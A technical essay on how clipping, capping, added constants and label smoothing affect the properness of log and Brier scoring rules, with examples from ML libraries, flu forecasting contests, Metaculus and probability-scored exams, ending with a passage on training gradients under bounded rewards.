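Clipping the report to between 10% and 90% gives the same worst loss of 0.81 without rewarding exaggeration. The expected Brier losses under the two rules are as follows.

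| Belief | Honest, capped at 0.81 | 100%, capped at 0.81 | Honest, clipped at 90% | 100%, clipped at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.1875 | 0.2025 | 0.1875 | 0.2100 |
| 81% | 0.1539 | 0.1539 | 0.1539 | 0.1620 |
| 85% | 0.1275 | 0.1215 | 0.1275 | 0.1300 |
| 90% | 0.0900 | 0.0810 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| 95% | 0.0429 | 0.0405 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

The difference arises because clipping gives a correct report of 100% a loss of 0.01. For a forecaster who believes 90%, this adds 0.009 to the expected loss from claiming certainty, which is exactly what she would gain by exaggerating under the cap. That is the most any forecaster can gain under that rule. Clipped log loss works the same way.

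The gain of 0.009 is a tenth of the honest forecaster's expected loss at that belief. A cap is also a poor way to soften the Brier score, because keeping honest reporting optimal up to a belief of 99% requires a cap of at least 0.99, barely below the maximum uncapped penalty of 1.

Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, uses clipping in the scoring rule for an app that trains people to judge how confident they should be. Greenberg wanted to limit the worst score so that beginners could recover from a terrible prediction. Greenberg also suspected that a few enormous losses would make people afraid to state high confidence. The app either prevents users from entering probabilities above a chosen maximum or lowers those probabilities to the maximum before scoring. Greenberg states that the resulting rule is proper if the original was.

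The penalties can still be severe. Suppose the app uses the log score for a question with two options, caps reports at 99%, and gives zero points for a report of 50% and 10 points for a correct report of 99%. A wrong report of 99% or 100% then loses about 57 points.

### Does a limit matter if honest reports rarely reach it?

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM eBay*, defend a capped penalty on the grounds that honest participants almost never encounter the cap. They propose a marketplace for fine-tuned language models, which are models that someone has trained further for a particular use. A seller describes the style of a model's writing with a vector, r, which is a list of numbers. The platform has the model write some text, measures its style and obtains a noisy vector, y. The seller's payment then depends on the quadratic score

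2⟨r, y⟩ − |r|²,

where ⟨r, y⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and |r| is the length of r. If the true style is v and the measurement is right on average, a seller who reports r instead of v loses |r − v|² in expected score. The rule is therefore strictly proper without a limit.

A bad measurement could still give an honest seller a very low score, so the platform raises any score below −0.2 to −0.2. With the default settings, an honest seller's score averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The floor is four standard deviations below the average, so an honest seller reaches it about three times in 100,000.

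Shen and colleagues then limit the damage that the floor can do. Write η(r) for the average amount that the floor adds to the score of report r. They prove that a seller who reports r instead of v loses at least

|r − v|² − η(v) − η(r).

If η is at most some small ε for all reports near the truth, honest reporting is within 2ε of optimal. Shen and colleagues conclude that truthful reporting is essentially optimal with their settings, citing the low chance that an honest report reaches the floor.

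That chance determines η(v), but we can infer little from it about η(r), which is how much the floor helps a false report. For example, suppose the Brier score is capped at 0.81 and a forecaster believes an event has an 85% chance of happening. Neither her honest report nor any report close to it can reach the cap, so honesty is optimal among those reports. Without the cap, reporting 100% instead would raise her expected loss by 0.15² = 0.0225. But the cap lowers the expected loss of that report by 0.15 × 0.19 = 0.0285, so her expected loss is 0.006 lower if she reports 100% than if she is honest.

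In the marketplace, the conclusion still holds despite this objection if reports must have length one, as the measured style vectors do. The noise then has the same spread for every report, and the true style has the highest average score. Raising every score below −0.2 to −0.2 cannot change which report does best on average. A seller might still lie to attract more buyers, and Shen and colleagues show that honesty is optimal only if the extra profit from lying is no more than the score-based payments lost. Their market simulations don't test whether sellers would find a profitable lie, because a preset formula determines how much the simulated sellers exaggerate.

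The bound is informative for a yes/no forecast if the largest η across all possible reports, including 0% and 100%, is small compared with the differences in score that matter. For a Brier loss capped at c, this simple test limits the gain of a forecaster with a belief p of at least 50% to p(1 − c), which is the figure for a report of 0%. That report would be a foolish choice for her, so it helps to subtract each report's regret before looking for the largest gain. Under the log score, this subtraction is undefined for a report of 100%, because the regret without the cap and the amount the cap saves are both infinite. Calculating the gain directly shows that, with a floor of ε, no forecaster can gain more than ε nats by exaggerating, although the report that earns this gain may be 100% when her belief is 99%.

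## What changes with several outcomes, added constants or smoothed labels?

Clipped log loss is still proper for yes/no questions, but it can reward false certainty when there are three or more outcomes and the scorer clips each probability separately.

Suppose a forecaster gives three election candidates chances of 60%, 39.5% and 0.5%, and the scorer uses a floor of 0.01. The third candidate's 0.5% counts as 1%, and so would 0%. The forecaster can therefore report 0% for that candidate and scale the other two up to about 60.3% and 39.7%. If the third candidate wins, she loses 4.6 nats either way. If one of the others wins, her loss is smaller by ln(1/0.995). Her expected gain is

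0.995 × ln(1/0.995) ≈ 0.005 nats.

### Clipping with three or more outcomes

In a yes/no question, a scorer who raises 0.5% to 1% also lowers 99.5% to 99%, so the two probabilities still add up to 100%. With three candidates, no other probability is lowered to offset the increase, so the honest report adds up to 100.5% after clipping and the false one adds up to 101%.

The upper limit of 99% keeps clipping proper in the yes/no case, but no report reaches that limit here. Clipping each probability therefore has the same effect as capping the penalty, and it distorts the same range of beliefs. The forecaster does best to report zero for the third candidate whenever she thinks its chance is below about 2.7%. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* avoids this problem because its judges only choose between two answers.

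The gains from exaggerating also grow with the number of unlikely outcomes. Under a capped yes/no score with a floor of 0.01, a forecaster can gain at most 0.01 nats. But suppose a question has eleven possible answers, and she gives one of them 91% and each of the others 0.9%. If the scorer clips each probability separately, she gains 0.077 nats by claiming certainty.

Renormalising after clipping, which means dividing the clipped probabilities by their total, reduces the gain from misreporting but doesn't remove it. In the election example, the gain falls from 0.005 nats to about 0.000025. Some gain remains because the division pushes the third candidate's probability slightly below the floor, to 0.995% if the forecaster is honest and 0.990% if she reports zero. The lower figure is closer to the 0.5% she believes, so it gives her a better expected score. In the question with eleven answers,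 the gain from claiming certainty falls to 0.0004 nats.

To remove the gain completely, the scorer has to replace each report with the best permitted one. Among all distributions that give every outcome at least ε, the one with the lowest expected log loss under the report q is

q′ᵢ = max(ε, k qᵢ), with k chosen so that the total is one.

The scorer raises any probability below the floor to the floor, then multiplies the others by a common factor, k, so that the total is 1. The honest election forecast becomes 59.7%, 39.3% and 1%, with k at about 0.995. If the forecaster reports zero for the third candidate and scales up the others, k falls to 0.99 but the scored probabilities are the same, so she gains nothing. If the scaling pushes another probability below the floor, the scorer raises that one too and recalculates k. With two outcomes, this method is the same as ordinary clipping.

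The same kind of replacement keeps yes/no clipping proper. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) prove in *Properization* that it makes any scoring rule proper if every belief has a best report under that rule. As with yes/no clipping, the forecaster has no reason to distinguish a 0.5% chance from zero.

The Brier score stays proper without such a repair when each probability is clipped separately, because it adds up a squared error for each outcome, and each expected error depends only on the report and belief for that outcome. A designer who prefers logarithms can similarly treat each outcome as its own yes/no question, clip each report and add up the log losses. Unlike the ordinary log score, the total then also depends on the probabilities reported for outcomes that did not happen.

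### Why only the logarithm works

With three or more outcomes, a designer can't soften the penalty near zero by replacing the logarithm with another function of the probability given to what happened and still have a strictly proper score. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) proved this for differentiable functions in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, while studying how to score students' stated probabilities. McCutcheon gives a short proof in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*.

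Let f(r) be the loss when the outcome that happens had a reported probability of r. A forecaster has beliefs p₁, p₂ and p₃ about three outcomes and starts from an honest report. If she moves a tiny amount h of probability from the third outcome to the first, her expected loss changes by about

h × (p₁ f′(p₁) − p₃ f′(p₃)).

If the bracket weren't zero, she could lower her expected loss by shifting probability between the two outcomes. Honesty is therefore optimal only if p₁ f′(p₁) equals p₃ f′(p₃) for every possible pair of beliefs. Two large probabilities, such as 70% and 80%, can't occur together, but each can occur alongside the same small one, so x f′(x) must equal the same constant, −λ, for every x between 0 and 1. Then f′(x) = −λ/x, and f(x) is −λ ln x plus a constant.

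The constant may differ between outcomes, as Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2011) note in stating the theorem in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*. The constant does not affect which report is best.

The argument fails with two outcomes because the probability of one fixes the probability of the other. The condition then links x only with 1 − x, and many functions satisfy it, including the Brier loss (1 − x)². McCutcheon gives an example that adds a penalty to the Brier loss. The penalty is 1 if the forecast gave the actual outcome a probability between one third and two thirds, and 3 if it gave a probability below one third. This loss jumps at two points but is still strictly proper for yes/no questions.

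McCutcheon also shows that the theorem holds even if f is not differentiable, as long as the loss falls strictly as r rises and reaches zero at r = 1. A capped log loss is flat below the floor, so this version does not cover it, but the election example already rules it out.

The theorem doesn't apply to the repaired clip because k depends on the whole report. As a result, two forecasters who gave the same probability to the outcome that happened can receive different scores. With a floor of 0.01, if the first outcome happens, a report of 70%, 15% and 15% has a loss of 0.357 nats, while a report of 70%, 30% and 0% has a loss of 0.367 nats.

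McCutcheon considers this kind of dependence unfair. For example, someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads 70%. Amy gives tails with a six 10% and tails without a six 20%, while Beatrice gives each 15%. If the coin lands heads, Amy's Brier loss is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135, although nobody rolled the die. The repaired clip has the same fault in a milder form, because its score depends on how probability is split among the other outcomes only when a report goes below the floor.

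Shuford and his colleagues saw a problem with the log score, the only rule that passes their test. McCutcheon quotes them asking "how can one give a student a score of minus infinity?" and replies that the log score is harsh only to people who deserve it. Someone who gives a one-in-a-trillion chance to something that then happens is penalized about 40 bits, or 28 nats, and only a report of exactly zero receives an infinite penalty. This is a fair reply for students, who can always write a small number instead of zero, but it helps less when a computer has rounded the number to zero or someone has recorded the wrong outcome.

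### Adding a constant before the logarithm

Some programs avoid the log of zero by adding a small constant to every probability. A yes/no forecaster then scores ln(q + ε) if the event happens and ln(1 − q + ε) if it does not. The expected score is

p ln(q + ε) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q + ε).

Setting the slope to zero gives p(1 − q + ε) = (1 − p)(q + ε), and solving for q gives the best report:

q = p + ε(2p − 1).

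With ε = 0.01, a forecaster who believes 95% does best by reporting 95.9%, and one who believes 70% does best by reporting 70.4%. For any belief other than 50%, the best report is further from 50% than the belief itself, and for beliefs above about 99.02% it is 100%.

With a cap that has the same floor, the best report for a 95% belief is still 95%, but the best report for a 97.5% belief is 100%. The added constant changes the best report for nearly every belief, though never by more than one percentage point. The exaggeration also improves the expected score very little. At a belief of 95%, reporting 95.9% instead of 95% improves it by 0.0007 nats.

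Mixing the report with a uniform distribution has the same effect. With K possible outcomes, the scorer replaces each reported probability qᵢ with

(1 − m)qᵢ + m/K

and takes the logarithm. Metaculus, for example, mixes a little of a uniform distribution into forecasts of continuous quantities. The forecaster wants the mixture to equal her belief, so she should report (pᵢ − m/K)/(1 − m), or as near to that as she can get without going below zero. With two outcomes and m = 0.02, a 95% belief again becomes a report of 95.9%. If the platform displays the mixture as her forecast, readers still see 95%. Those who see only what she typed will think she is more confident than she is.

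Adding a constant is a form of mixing. Dividing qᵢ + ε by 1 + Kε turns it into a mixture with m = Kε/(1 + Kε), and the division changes every score by the same amount. Because m grows with K, a constant that is harmless for yes/no questions can do a lot of damage when there are many outcomes. With 100 possible answers and ε = 0.01, the added constants total 1, as much as all the reported probabilities combined. A forecaster who believes one answer has a 40% chance and spreads the rest evenly would then maximize their expected score by reporting 79% for that answer.

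A reader who knows the constant ε and trusts the forecaster to maximise her score can recover her belief about a yes/no question from any report q strictly between 0 and 1 by calculating (q + ε)/(1 + 2ε). Alternatively, the scorer could make the adjustment using Brehmer and Gneiting's construction. Apart from a constant, the resulting score for K outcomes is log loss with the repaired clip and a floor of ε/(1 + Kε).

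### Smoothed labels

Developers who train classifiers often use label smoothing, which changes the outcome used for scoring instead of the reported probability. Keras' *Probabilistic losses*, the documentation for a widely used neural network library, describes the version for yes/no outcomes. With smoothing strength s, the correct answer counts as 1 − s/2 instead of 1, and the wrong answer as s/2 instead of 0. The option is off by default in Keras 3.

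If the forecaster believes p, the average smoothed outcome is p(1 − s/2) + (1 − p)s/2. Log loss is lowest when the report equals this average, so the best report is

q = (1 − s)p + s/2,

which is closer to 50% than her belief. A strength of 0.02 therefore shifts beliefs by about as much as an added constant of 0.01, in the opposite direction.

| Belief | Best report, constant of 0.01 added | Best report, labels smoothed by 0.02 |
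|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 69.6% |
| 95% | 95.9% | 94.1% |
| 99% | 99.98% | 98.02% |
| 99.5% | 100% | 98.51% |

With a smoothing strength of 0.1, even someone who is certain does best by reporting 95%. A model trained to the optimum on smoothed labels understates its confidence, which is a problem for anyone who uses its probabilities to decide whether a risk is below 1%.

Brehmer and Gneiting describe the same effect for forecasts of measured quantities, such as temperature. If the scorer adds random noise to the measurement, the forecaster's best report is her belief blurred by the same noise. Recording errors have this effect unintentionally. At the low end of the range that Paleka and colleagues cite, 1% of yes/no outcomes are recorded the wrong way round. A forecaster who is 99.9% sure of an event should then report 98.9% under ordinary log loss, which is her honest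 forecast of what the record will show but understates her belief about the event.

Label smoothing makes the penalty for a report of 100% infinite even when the event happens, because the smoothed label always leaves some weight on the event not happening. A program that smooths labels still needs protection against taking the log of zero.

Smoothing can, however, cancel the distortion from mixing. If the scorer smooths the labels with strength s and mixes the report with a uniform distribution at equal weight, m = s, expected loss is lowest when the mixture equals (1 − s)p + s/2. This happens only when the forecaster reports p. For s = 0.02, the largest possible loss is 4.56 nats.

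### What common libraries do

The log-loss functions in standard machine-learning libraries avoid the log of zero in different ways. Scikit-learn's *log_loss*, RAPIDS's *cuml.metrics.log_loss* (which runs on graphics processors) and mlr-org's *classif_logloss* (written for the statistical language R) all clip probabilities at both ends. The R function clips only the probability of the true class, but the result is the same as clipping all of them, because no other probability enters the score.

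PyTorch caps the penalty, while PaddlePaddle's *log_loss* adds a constant of 10⁻⁴ to each probability before taking the logarithm. TensorFlow's *tf.compat.v1.losses.log_loss*, kept for older programs, adds 10⁻⁷.

The loss for a correct report of 100% distinguishes clipping from capping, and it also shows whether the program adds a constant. An added constant makes this loss slightly negative, because the program takes the logarithm of a number above 1. The default settings give the following yes/no losses in nats, assuming double precision for scikit-learn.

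| Library | Method | Correct report of 100% | Wrong report of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | clips the report | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.0 |
| RAPIDS | clips the report | 10⁻¹⁵ | 34.5 |
| mlr-org | clips the report | 10⁻¹⁵ | 34.5 |
| PyTorch | caps the penalty | 0 | 100 |
| TensorFlow | adds a constant | −10⁻⁷ | 16.1 |
| PaddlePaddle | adds a constant | −0.0001 | 9.2 |

None of these defaults would noticeably distort an ordinary forecast. PaddlePaddle's constant is the largest, and it moves a 95% belief only to 95.009%. But users can change the constant, and raising it to 0.01 to limit a few large losses produces the distortions in the earlier table. The choice of method also affects the gradients in training.

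The floor can also change without anyone setting it, as in scikit-learn, where it equals the precision of the probabilities' number format. That is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision and 10⁻⁷ in single precision. In half precision, a compact format common in AI work, it is about 0.001, large enough to hide the difference between a 99.9% forecast and a claim of certainty. A fixed floor of 10⁻¹⁵ doesn't vary with the format, but in single precision 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ rounds to exactly 1, so the upper limit disappears.

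With several outcomes, it also matters whether the program renormalises the probabilities after clipping. An example in an older release of TensorFlow's documentation for *tf.keras.metrics.CategoricalCrossentropy* clips three probabilities to 0.05, 0.95 and 10⁻⁷, then takes logarithms without renormalising. Their total exceeds one by a negligible 10⁻⁷. But a developer who used the same method with a floor of 0.01 would reward the forecaster in the election example for reporting that the third candidate cannot win.

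## How have exams and forecasting tournaments handled extreme forecasts?

Exams used the truncated log score decades before AI developers did. In the 1960s, Shuford and colleagues proposed that students taking a multiple-choice exam assign a probability to each answer and be scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave the correct one. They truncated the function to avoid infinite penalties. Teachers and researchers used versions of this score for at least twenty years.

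### The truncated log score in exams

The simplest version gives a student 1 + log₁₀ x marks for putting probability x on the correct answer. Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys (1978), in *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items*, call it one of the most defensible and practical formulas in theory. Putting 80% on the correct answer earns about 0.90 marks (they print 0.92). With a floor of 0.01 on x, marks run from −1 to 1. Shuford calls this range typical in *How to Shorten a Test and Increase Its Reliability and Validity*, a report for the US Air Force.

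RAND, a research institute working for the US Defense Department, developed a computerised version. Shuford and Brown (1974), in *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement*, print the formula as

S(r) = 50 log₁₀(kr), for r of at least 0.01,

where r is the probability on the correct answer and k is the number of answers. A student who spreads her probability evenly scores zero. With two answers, the score runs from about −85 to 15 points, and with three it runs from about −76 to 24. Rippey adds 76 points to the three-answer version, which makes the range roughly 0 to 100.

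Shuford and Brown describe the floor as a restriction on the probabilities students may enter, which makes measurements of very small probabilities somewhat less accurate. They suggest a much lower floor where those probabilities matter. If the restriction applies to every answer, it doesn't reward exaggeration.

Shuford and Brown's examples let a student put 100% on one answer and lose only a limited number of points if it is wrong. Because the penalty is capped, a student who is 98% sure gets the best expected score by reporting 100%. Shuford and Brown state that any departure from the honest report lowers the expected score, but with this cap that is true only for probabilities between 2.7% and 97.3%, the range Rippey gives.

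On a question with three answers, each probability has to fall inside the range. A student who believes 95%, 2.5% and 2.5% does best by reporting 100% for the first answer, although 95% is well below the upper limit. She gains about 0.06 points on Rippey's scale.

Rippey's program also accepts only multiples of 10%, and this matters more than the truncation. On a question with two answers, a student who is nearly sure must choose between 90% and 100%. Her expected score is higher at 100% once her belief passes about 96%, whether the program clips the report or caps the penalty. Without a limit, she would lose infinitely many points for a wrong answer at 100%, so she would have to enter 90% even if she believed 99.9%. Because the scale is so coarse, the truncation brings her answer closer to her belief.

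Poizner and colleagues tested the method on students at the University of Oklahoma. They first gave 32 students a four-page explanation of how the scoring worked and why honesty was the best strategy. The students then averaged 7.59 correct answers on an eight-item quiz about it. In the main experiment, 507 students answered questions on obscure topics such as the construction of Kentucky rifles. Fact sheets gave each student enough information to rule out one, two, three or four of the five answers. A third of the students gave probabilities, a third ranked the answers and the rest chose one. Both probabilities and rankings produced more reliable scores than ordinary marking.

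The experiment provides little evidence about near-certainty, however. A student who used the fact sheet properly would assign equal probabilities to four, three or two answers, or be certain of one. None of those probabilities falls between 97.3% and 100%, where the cap rewards exaggeration.

The method spread beyond these experiments. Rippey mentions an Open University course on risk in England and a RAND version for PLATO, an early computer-based teaching system. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, a paper on engineering education, describes multiple-choice midterms at Stanford, the University of Illinois and the University of Texas at Austin in which students assign a probability to every answer. Brown and Shuford (1973), in *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence*, proposed that intelligence analysts also state numerical probabilities, partly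 because their forecasts could then be scored. A 1% floor is probably a bigger problem for analysts than for students, since an analyst may need to distinguish a 0.1% chance of an attack from a 1% chance.

### A flu forecast of zero

FluSight is an influenza forecasting contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Teams forecast when the flu season will start and peak, how severe the peak will be, and what share of outpatient visits will involve flu-like symptoms over the next four weeks. They divide their probability among bins, such as individual weeks. According to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*, the contest introduced a log score in 2014–15 and finalized the score's form before the 2015–16 season.

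CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, an undated page of rules for one season, gives a score of −10 when a team assigned zero probability to the outcome, because the logarithm is then undefined. It doesn't limit any other score, so a team that gave the outcome a one-in-a-million chance would score −13.8, worse than a team that gave it no chance.

| Probability on what happened | −10 for zero only | All scores capped at −10 |
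|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −6.9 | −6.9 |
| 0.01% | −9.2 | −9.2 |
| 0.001% | −11.5 | −10 |
| 0.0001% | −13.8 | −10 |
| 0 | −10 | −10 |

As with the capped log score, a team does best to report zero when it believes an outcome's chance, δ, is less than about e times the floor. A score of −10 corresponds to a floor of e⁻¹⁰, so the crossing point is

δ = e⁻⁹ ≈ 0.012%, or about one in 8,100.

The same crossing point applies when the organisers cap every score at −10, but the gains differ. For a one-in-a-million outcome, a team gains about five times as much by reporting zero under the first rule as under this cap. Under either rule, the gain on a single outcome is at most 0.000045 nats. Gains can add up over many unlikely bins, but a hundred bins, each with a probability of e⁻¹⁰, would add only about 0.005 nats in total.

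Later accounts describe a true cap. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* reports that the rules for 2016–17 to 2018–19 raised every score below −10 to −10. *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* gives the formula as max(−10, ln p).

Bracher and colleagues are right that truncation makes the log score improper under either version, though teams had almost nothing to gain from exploiting it. They also object that the cutoff is arbitrary, and recommend scores for epidemic forecasts that stay finite without one. Under those scores, forecasts get credit for being close to the outcome. In one of their examples, two forecasts centre on 60 and 80 cases and the true count is 190. The first gets a slightly better log score, −9.37 against −9.69, because it is more spread out. The second does better on their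 weighted interval score, which measures how far a forecast's ranges were from the outcome.

The rules on the CDC page may leave a larger loophole, because they treat a forecast as incomplete if its probabilities add up to more than 1.1. Unless the organisers rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, a team could have multiplied all of them by 1.1 and gained ln 1.1, or 0.095 nats, on every forecast. That is about 2,000 times the most it could gain by reporting zero for a single unlikely outcome.

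### Credit for neighbouring bins

A separate dispute was over whether FluSight should give credit for near misses. Under the rules on the CDC page, a forecast's score was the logarithm of the total probability it gave to the correct bin and the bins on either side. A team that gave 20%, 30% and 10% to weeks 44, 45 and 46 would score ln 0.6, or −0.51, if the season started in week 45. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019) gives the same formula. In later seasons, the contest counted five bins on each side for forecasts of flu levels, so any value within half a percentage point counted as correct.

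The organisers wanted a score that measured useful accuracy and that public health officials could understand, but the one they chose rewards teams for overstating their confidence. *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster who is sure that the flu season will peak in week 3, 4 or 5 and thinks all three equally likely. If she reports those probabilities, she scores ln(2/3) when the peak comes in week 3 or 5 and zero, the best possible score, when it comes in week 4, for an average of −0.270. If she claims to be certain of week 4, she scores zero in all three cases.

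Bracher explains this by blurring the forecast, or replacing each bin's probability with the average over its window. The contest's score is the ordinary log score of this blurred forecast, plus a constant. The forecaster therefore wants the blurred version to match her belief, so she has to submit a sharper forecast. Mixing a forecast with a uniform distribution has a similar effect, but blurring can also move the forecast's peak. In another of Bracher's examples, a forecaster gives week 2 a 60% chance and spreads the rest over weeks 3 to 6. Her best report assigns about 91% to week 3 and none to week 2, which raises her expected score from −0.417 to −0.256.

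Bracher then applied the method to real forecasts that a successful team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had made for the 2016–17 season. Sharpening the forecasts improved the average score for all seven targets, by 0.03 to 0.11 nats. The largest gain was for flu levels one week ahead, where the score rose from −0.30 to −0.19. The geometric mean of the probability on the correct window therefore rose from 74% to 83%. The sharpened forecasts were often isolated spikes with gaps between them, which Bracher thought unlikely to be useful to health officials.

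Bracher first raised the problem in a letter to the journal PNAS in 2019. Reich and colleagues replied for the organisers that they had seen no manipulation and that using the ordinary log score would have changed the rankings little. Bracher also strongly doubted that anyone had gamed the score on purpose, but pointed out that a team could game it by accident. Forecasters often tune a model by keeping the settings that score best on past data, and doing this with the contest's score can favour overconfident forecasts.

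At least one team avoided much of this risk by using the ordinary log score to choose the weights for combining its models and for most of its internal testing (Brooks, Farrow and colleagues, 2018, *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*).

The reply is good evidence that the rule did little harm to past contests, but weaker evidence about the incentive, because the rankings would also have changed little if nobody had yet tuned a model to exploit the rule. From 2019–20 the contest counted only the correct bin, a change that *Accurate influenza forecasts* attributes to the exchange. Bracher and Reich later wrote the 2021 paper on epidemic scores together.

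### Metaculus restricts what forecasters can enter

Metaculus doesn't accept yes/no forecasts below 0.1% or above 99.9%, according to its *Scores FAQ* as it stood in September 2025. The FAQ has no separate scoring rules for AI forecasters. Its Baseline score, which compares a forecast with chance, is

100 × (1 + log₂ r)

on a yes/no question, where r is the probability on what happened. A forecast of 50% scores zero. The best possible score is +99.9, and the worst is −897, for a forecast of 99.9% that turns out wrong.

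When a platform limits the probabilities forecasters can enter, they still do best by entering their belief or the nearest permitted value. If Metaculus instead accepted 100% and capped the penalty at −897, anyone with a belief above about 99.73% would do best by claiming certainty. Limiting entries does hide some information, because readers can't tell a forecaster who believes 99.9% from one who believes 99.999%.

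For a quantity such as a price or a date, a forecaster draws a probability curve over a range of values, and the score depends on the curve's height at the true value. Metaculus adds a uniform layer to every curve, with a height of 0.01 when the whole range has length one. This layer holds about 1% of the total probability, so any tenth of the range receives at least about 0.1%. As a result, the worst possible Baseline score is −230.

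A forecaster could offset the added layer by drawing a slightly sharper curve, but she would rarely need to change much. To get a final height of 5, for example, she would draw about 5.04. The layer matters more in the tails, where she can't express a belief that corresponds to a height below 0.01.

Metaculus uses the word "truncation" for a different rule, which also discourages false certainty. The site averages scores over the time a question is open. Its FAQ gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, a question that can resolve early only if the answer is yes. If the average covered only the days before the question resolved, a forecaster could start near 100% and lower her forecast towards the deadline. An early landing would then give her a high average score, while a "no" would average her early mistakes with her better later forecasts. Metaculus removes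 this advantage by scoring the remaining days as zero when a question resolves early.

### When the prize undoes the scoring rule

Shuford and Brown warned in 1974 that entrants may care more about a prize or a pass mark than about their expected score. If only the top student wins a prize, students have a reason to exaggerate their confidence, because a very low score is no worse for them than a mediocre one. If the prize requires a perfect score, they should put 100% on one answer to every question, however unsure they are.

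A pass mark can have the opposite effect. Shuford and Brown consider an exam with 20 two-answer questions, each scored as 1 + log₂ r, where r is the probability the student reported for the correct answer. A report of 50% earns nothing, and a correct report of 100% earns one point. The pass mark is 0.58 points in total. A student believes she has an 80% chance of picking the right answer to each question, and she plans to report the same probability for her pick every time.

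If she reports 80%, she gains 0.68 points for each right answer and loses 1.32 for each wrong one, so she needs 14 right answers to pass. If she reports 60%, she gains 0.26 points for each right answer and loses 0.32 for each wrong one, so she needs 12. Reporting 60% instead of 80% lowers her chance of failing from 8.7% to 1.0%. Even if her belief were 70% or 90%, the best report would still be 60%, because the best report depends only on the pass mark and the number of questions.

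A shift of 20 percentage points is far larger than any that truncating the score would cause. Shuford and Brown thought the effect would be weaker in a real exam, where a student is surer of some answers than others. They recommended making rewards proportional to points, and suggested not telling students in advance how many questions there are or how hard they will be.

Until March 2024, Metaculus divided tournament prizes in a way that could almost completely undo its scoring rule. It used a logarithmic score to compare each forecast with the median of the other forecasts, then added up each entrant's scores. Prize money was proportional to the exponential of that total, multiplied by the share of the time the entrant had been forecasting.

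Taking the exponential cancels the logarithm. If a forecaster reports q throughout a yes/no question and the median of the others is m, the question multiplies her result by q/m if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. With a belief of p, she expects a factor of

pq/m + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(1 − m).

This is a straight line in q, like the naive rule that pays a forecaster the probability she gave to what happened. Suppose that she believes 80% and the median is 70%. Her expected factor is 1.05 if she is honest and 1.14 if she reports 99.9%. If she believes 65%, she does best by reporting 0.1% for an event she thinks will probably happen. (This assumes natural logarithms and a field so large that her own result barely changes the total. In a small field the incentive is weaker, because nobody can win more than the whole prize pool.)

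The system that replaced it uses the Peer score, which is the difference between an entrant's log score and the average log score of the others. An entrant can't affect the others' scores, so the Peer score is as proper as the log score. Metaculus adds up each entrant's Peer scores and divides the prize money in proportion to the squares of the positive totals. Entrants with a negative total get nothing. Squaring is meant to encourage people to forecast early and on every question.

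Metaculus calls this method "effectively proper" for the top quarter of forecasters when a tournament has enough independent questions. It admits that forecasters with total scores near zero might win a tiny amount of money by making their forecasts more extreme, and advises them to ignore this possibility.

For an entrant who is almost sure to finish above zero, the expected square of her total score is μ² + σ², where μ is her average total and σ is its standard deviation. Squaring therefore rewards variance as well as skill. She can increase the variance by moving her forecasts away from those of the other entrants, which doesn't always mean moving them towards certainty.

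Suppose an entrant expects a total of 10 nats and believes an event has an 80% chance. Her best report is about 81% if everyone else reports 70%, and about 78.6% if everyone else reports 90%. In either case, giving that report instead of 80% raises her expected prize by only about a hundredth of a percent, so Metaculus's description is fair for entrants like her.

The incentive is stronger for a forecaster who agrees with the field. Suppose a tournament has 50 independent questions, and she and everyone else believe each event is 80% likely. If they all report 80%, her total is zero and she wins nothing. If she reports 90% on every question instead, she expects to finish about 2.2 nats below the others, but she has a 19% chance of finishing above zero, which happens if at least 43 of the events occur. A negative total costs her no money, so the gamble is worth taking if money is all she cares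 about. The limits of 0.1% and 99.9% don't prevent this, because 90% is well inside them.

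## What do language models learn to report when the reward is bounded?

A perfect optimiser would find the best report under a scoring rule, but training moves a model in small steps from its starting point, so the model may settle on a different report. Limiting the score can change which report is best, and can also weaken or reverse the training signal that would lead the model to that report.

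### Gradients beyond the limit

Suppose a classifier reports a probability q of 99.99% for a type of event whose true probability p is 95%. Developers usually train such a model by gradient descent, which adjusts its parameters in the direction that improves the score fastest. The network typically produces the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), and then converts them to q. The training signal therefore depends on how the expected score changes with the log-odds, which is the score's slope with respect to q multiplied by q(1 − q). For the ordinary log score, this product is p − q.

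With a floor of 0.001, the slopes at a report of 99.99% and a true rate of 95% are as follows.

| Score | Slope in the report | Slope in the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Log, no limit | −499 | −0.0499 |
| Log, report clipped | 0 | 0 |
| Log, penalty capped | +0.95 | +0.0001 |
| Brier | −0.0998 | −0.00001 |

The ordinary log score strongly pushes down an overconfident report above 99.9%. Clipping gives every report in that range the same score, so the slope is zero and the model receives no correction there, however often it is wrong.

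Where the penalty is capped, training pushes the report towards 100%, even though the best report under this cap is still 95%. The expected loss is 0.199 nats for reporting 95% and 0.345 for claiming certainty. Each event that happens nudges the report up, because a higher report would have scored better. The 5% of events that don't happen should pull it down, but they all incur the same capped penalty, so they have no effect on the gradient. The drift is slow because the slope in the log-odds is tiny.

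The Brier score's gradient points in the right direction but is 5,000 times weaker than the log score's, so training with a strictly proper score can also leave an overconfident classifier almost unchanged. In a real network, many questions share the same parameters, so training on other questions may change the probability it reports.

### How sampling can free a stuck model

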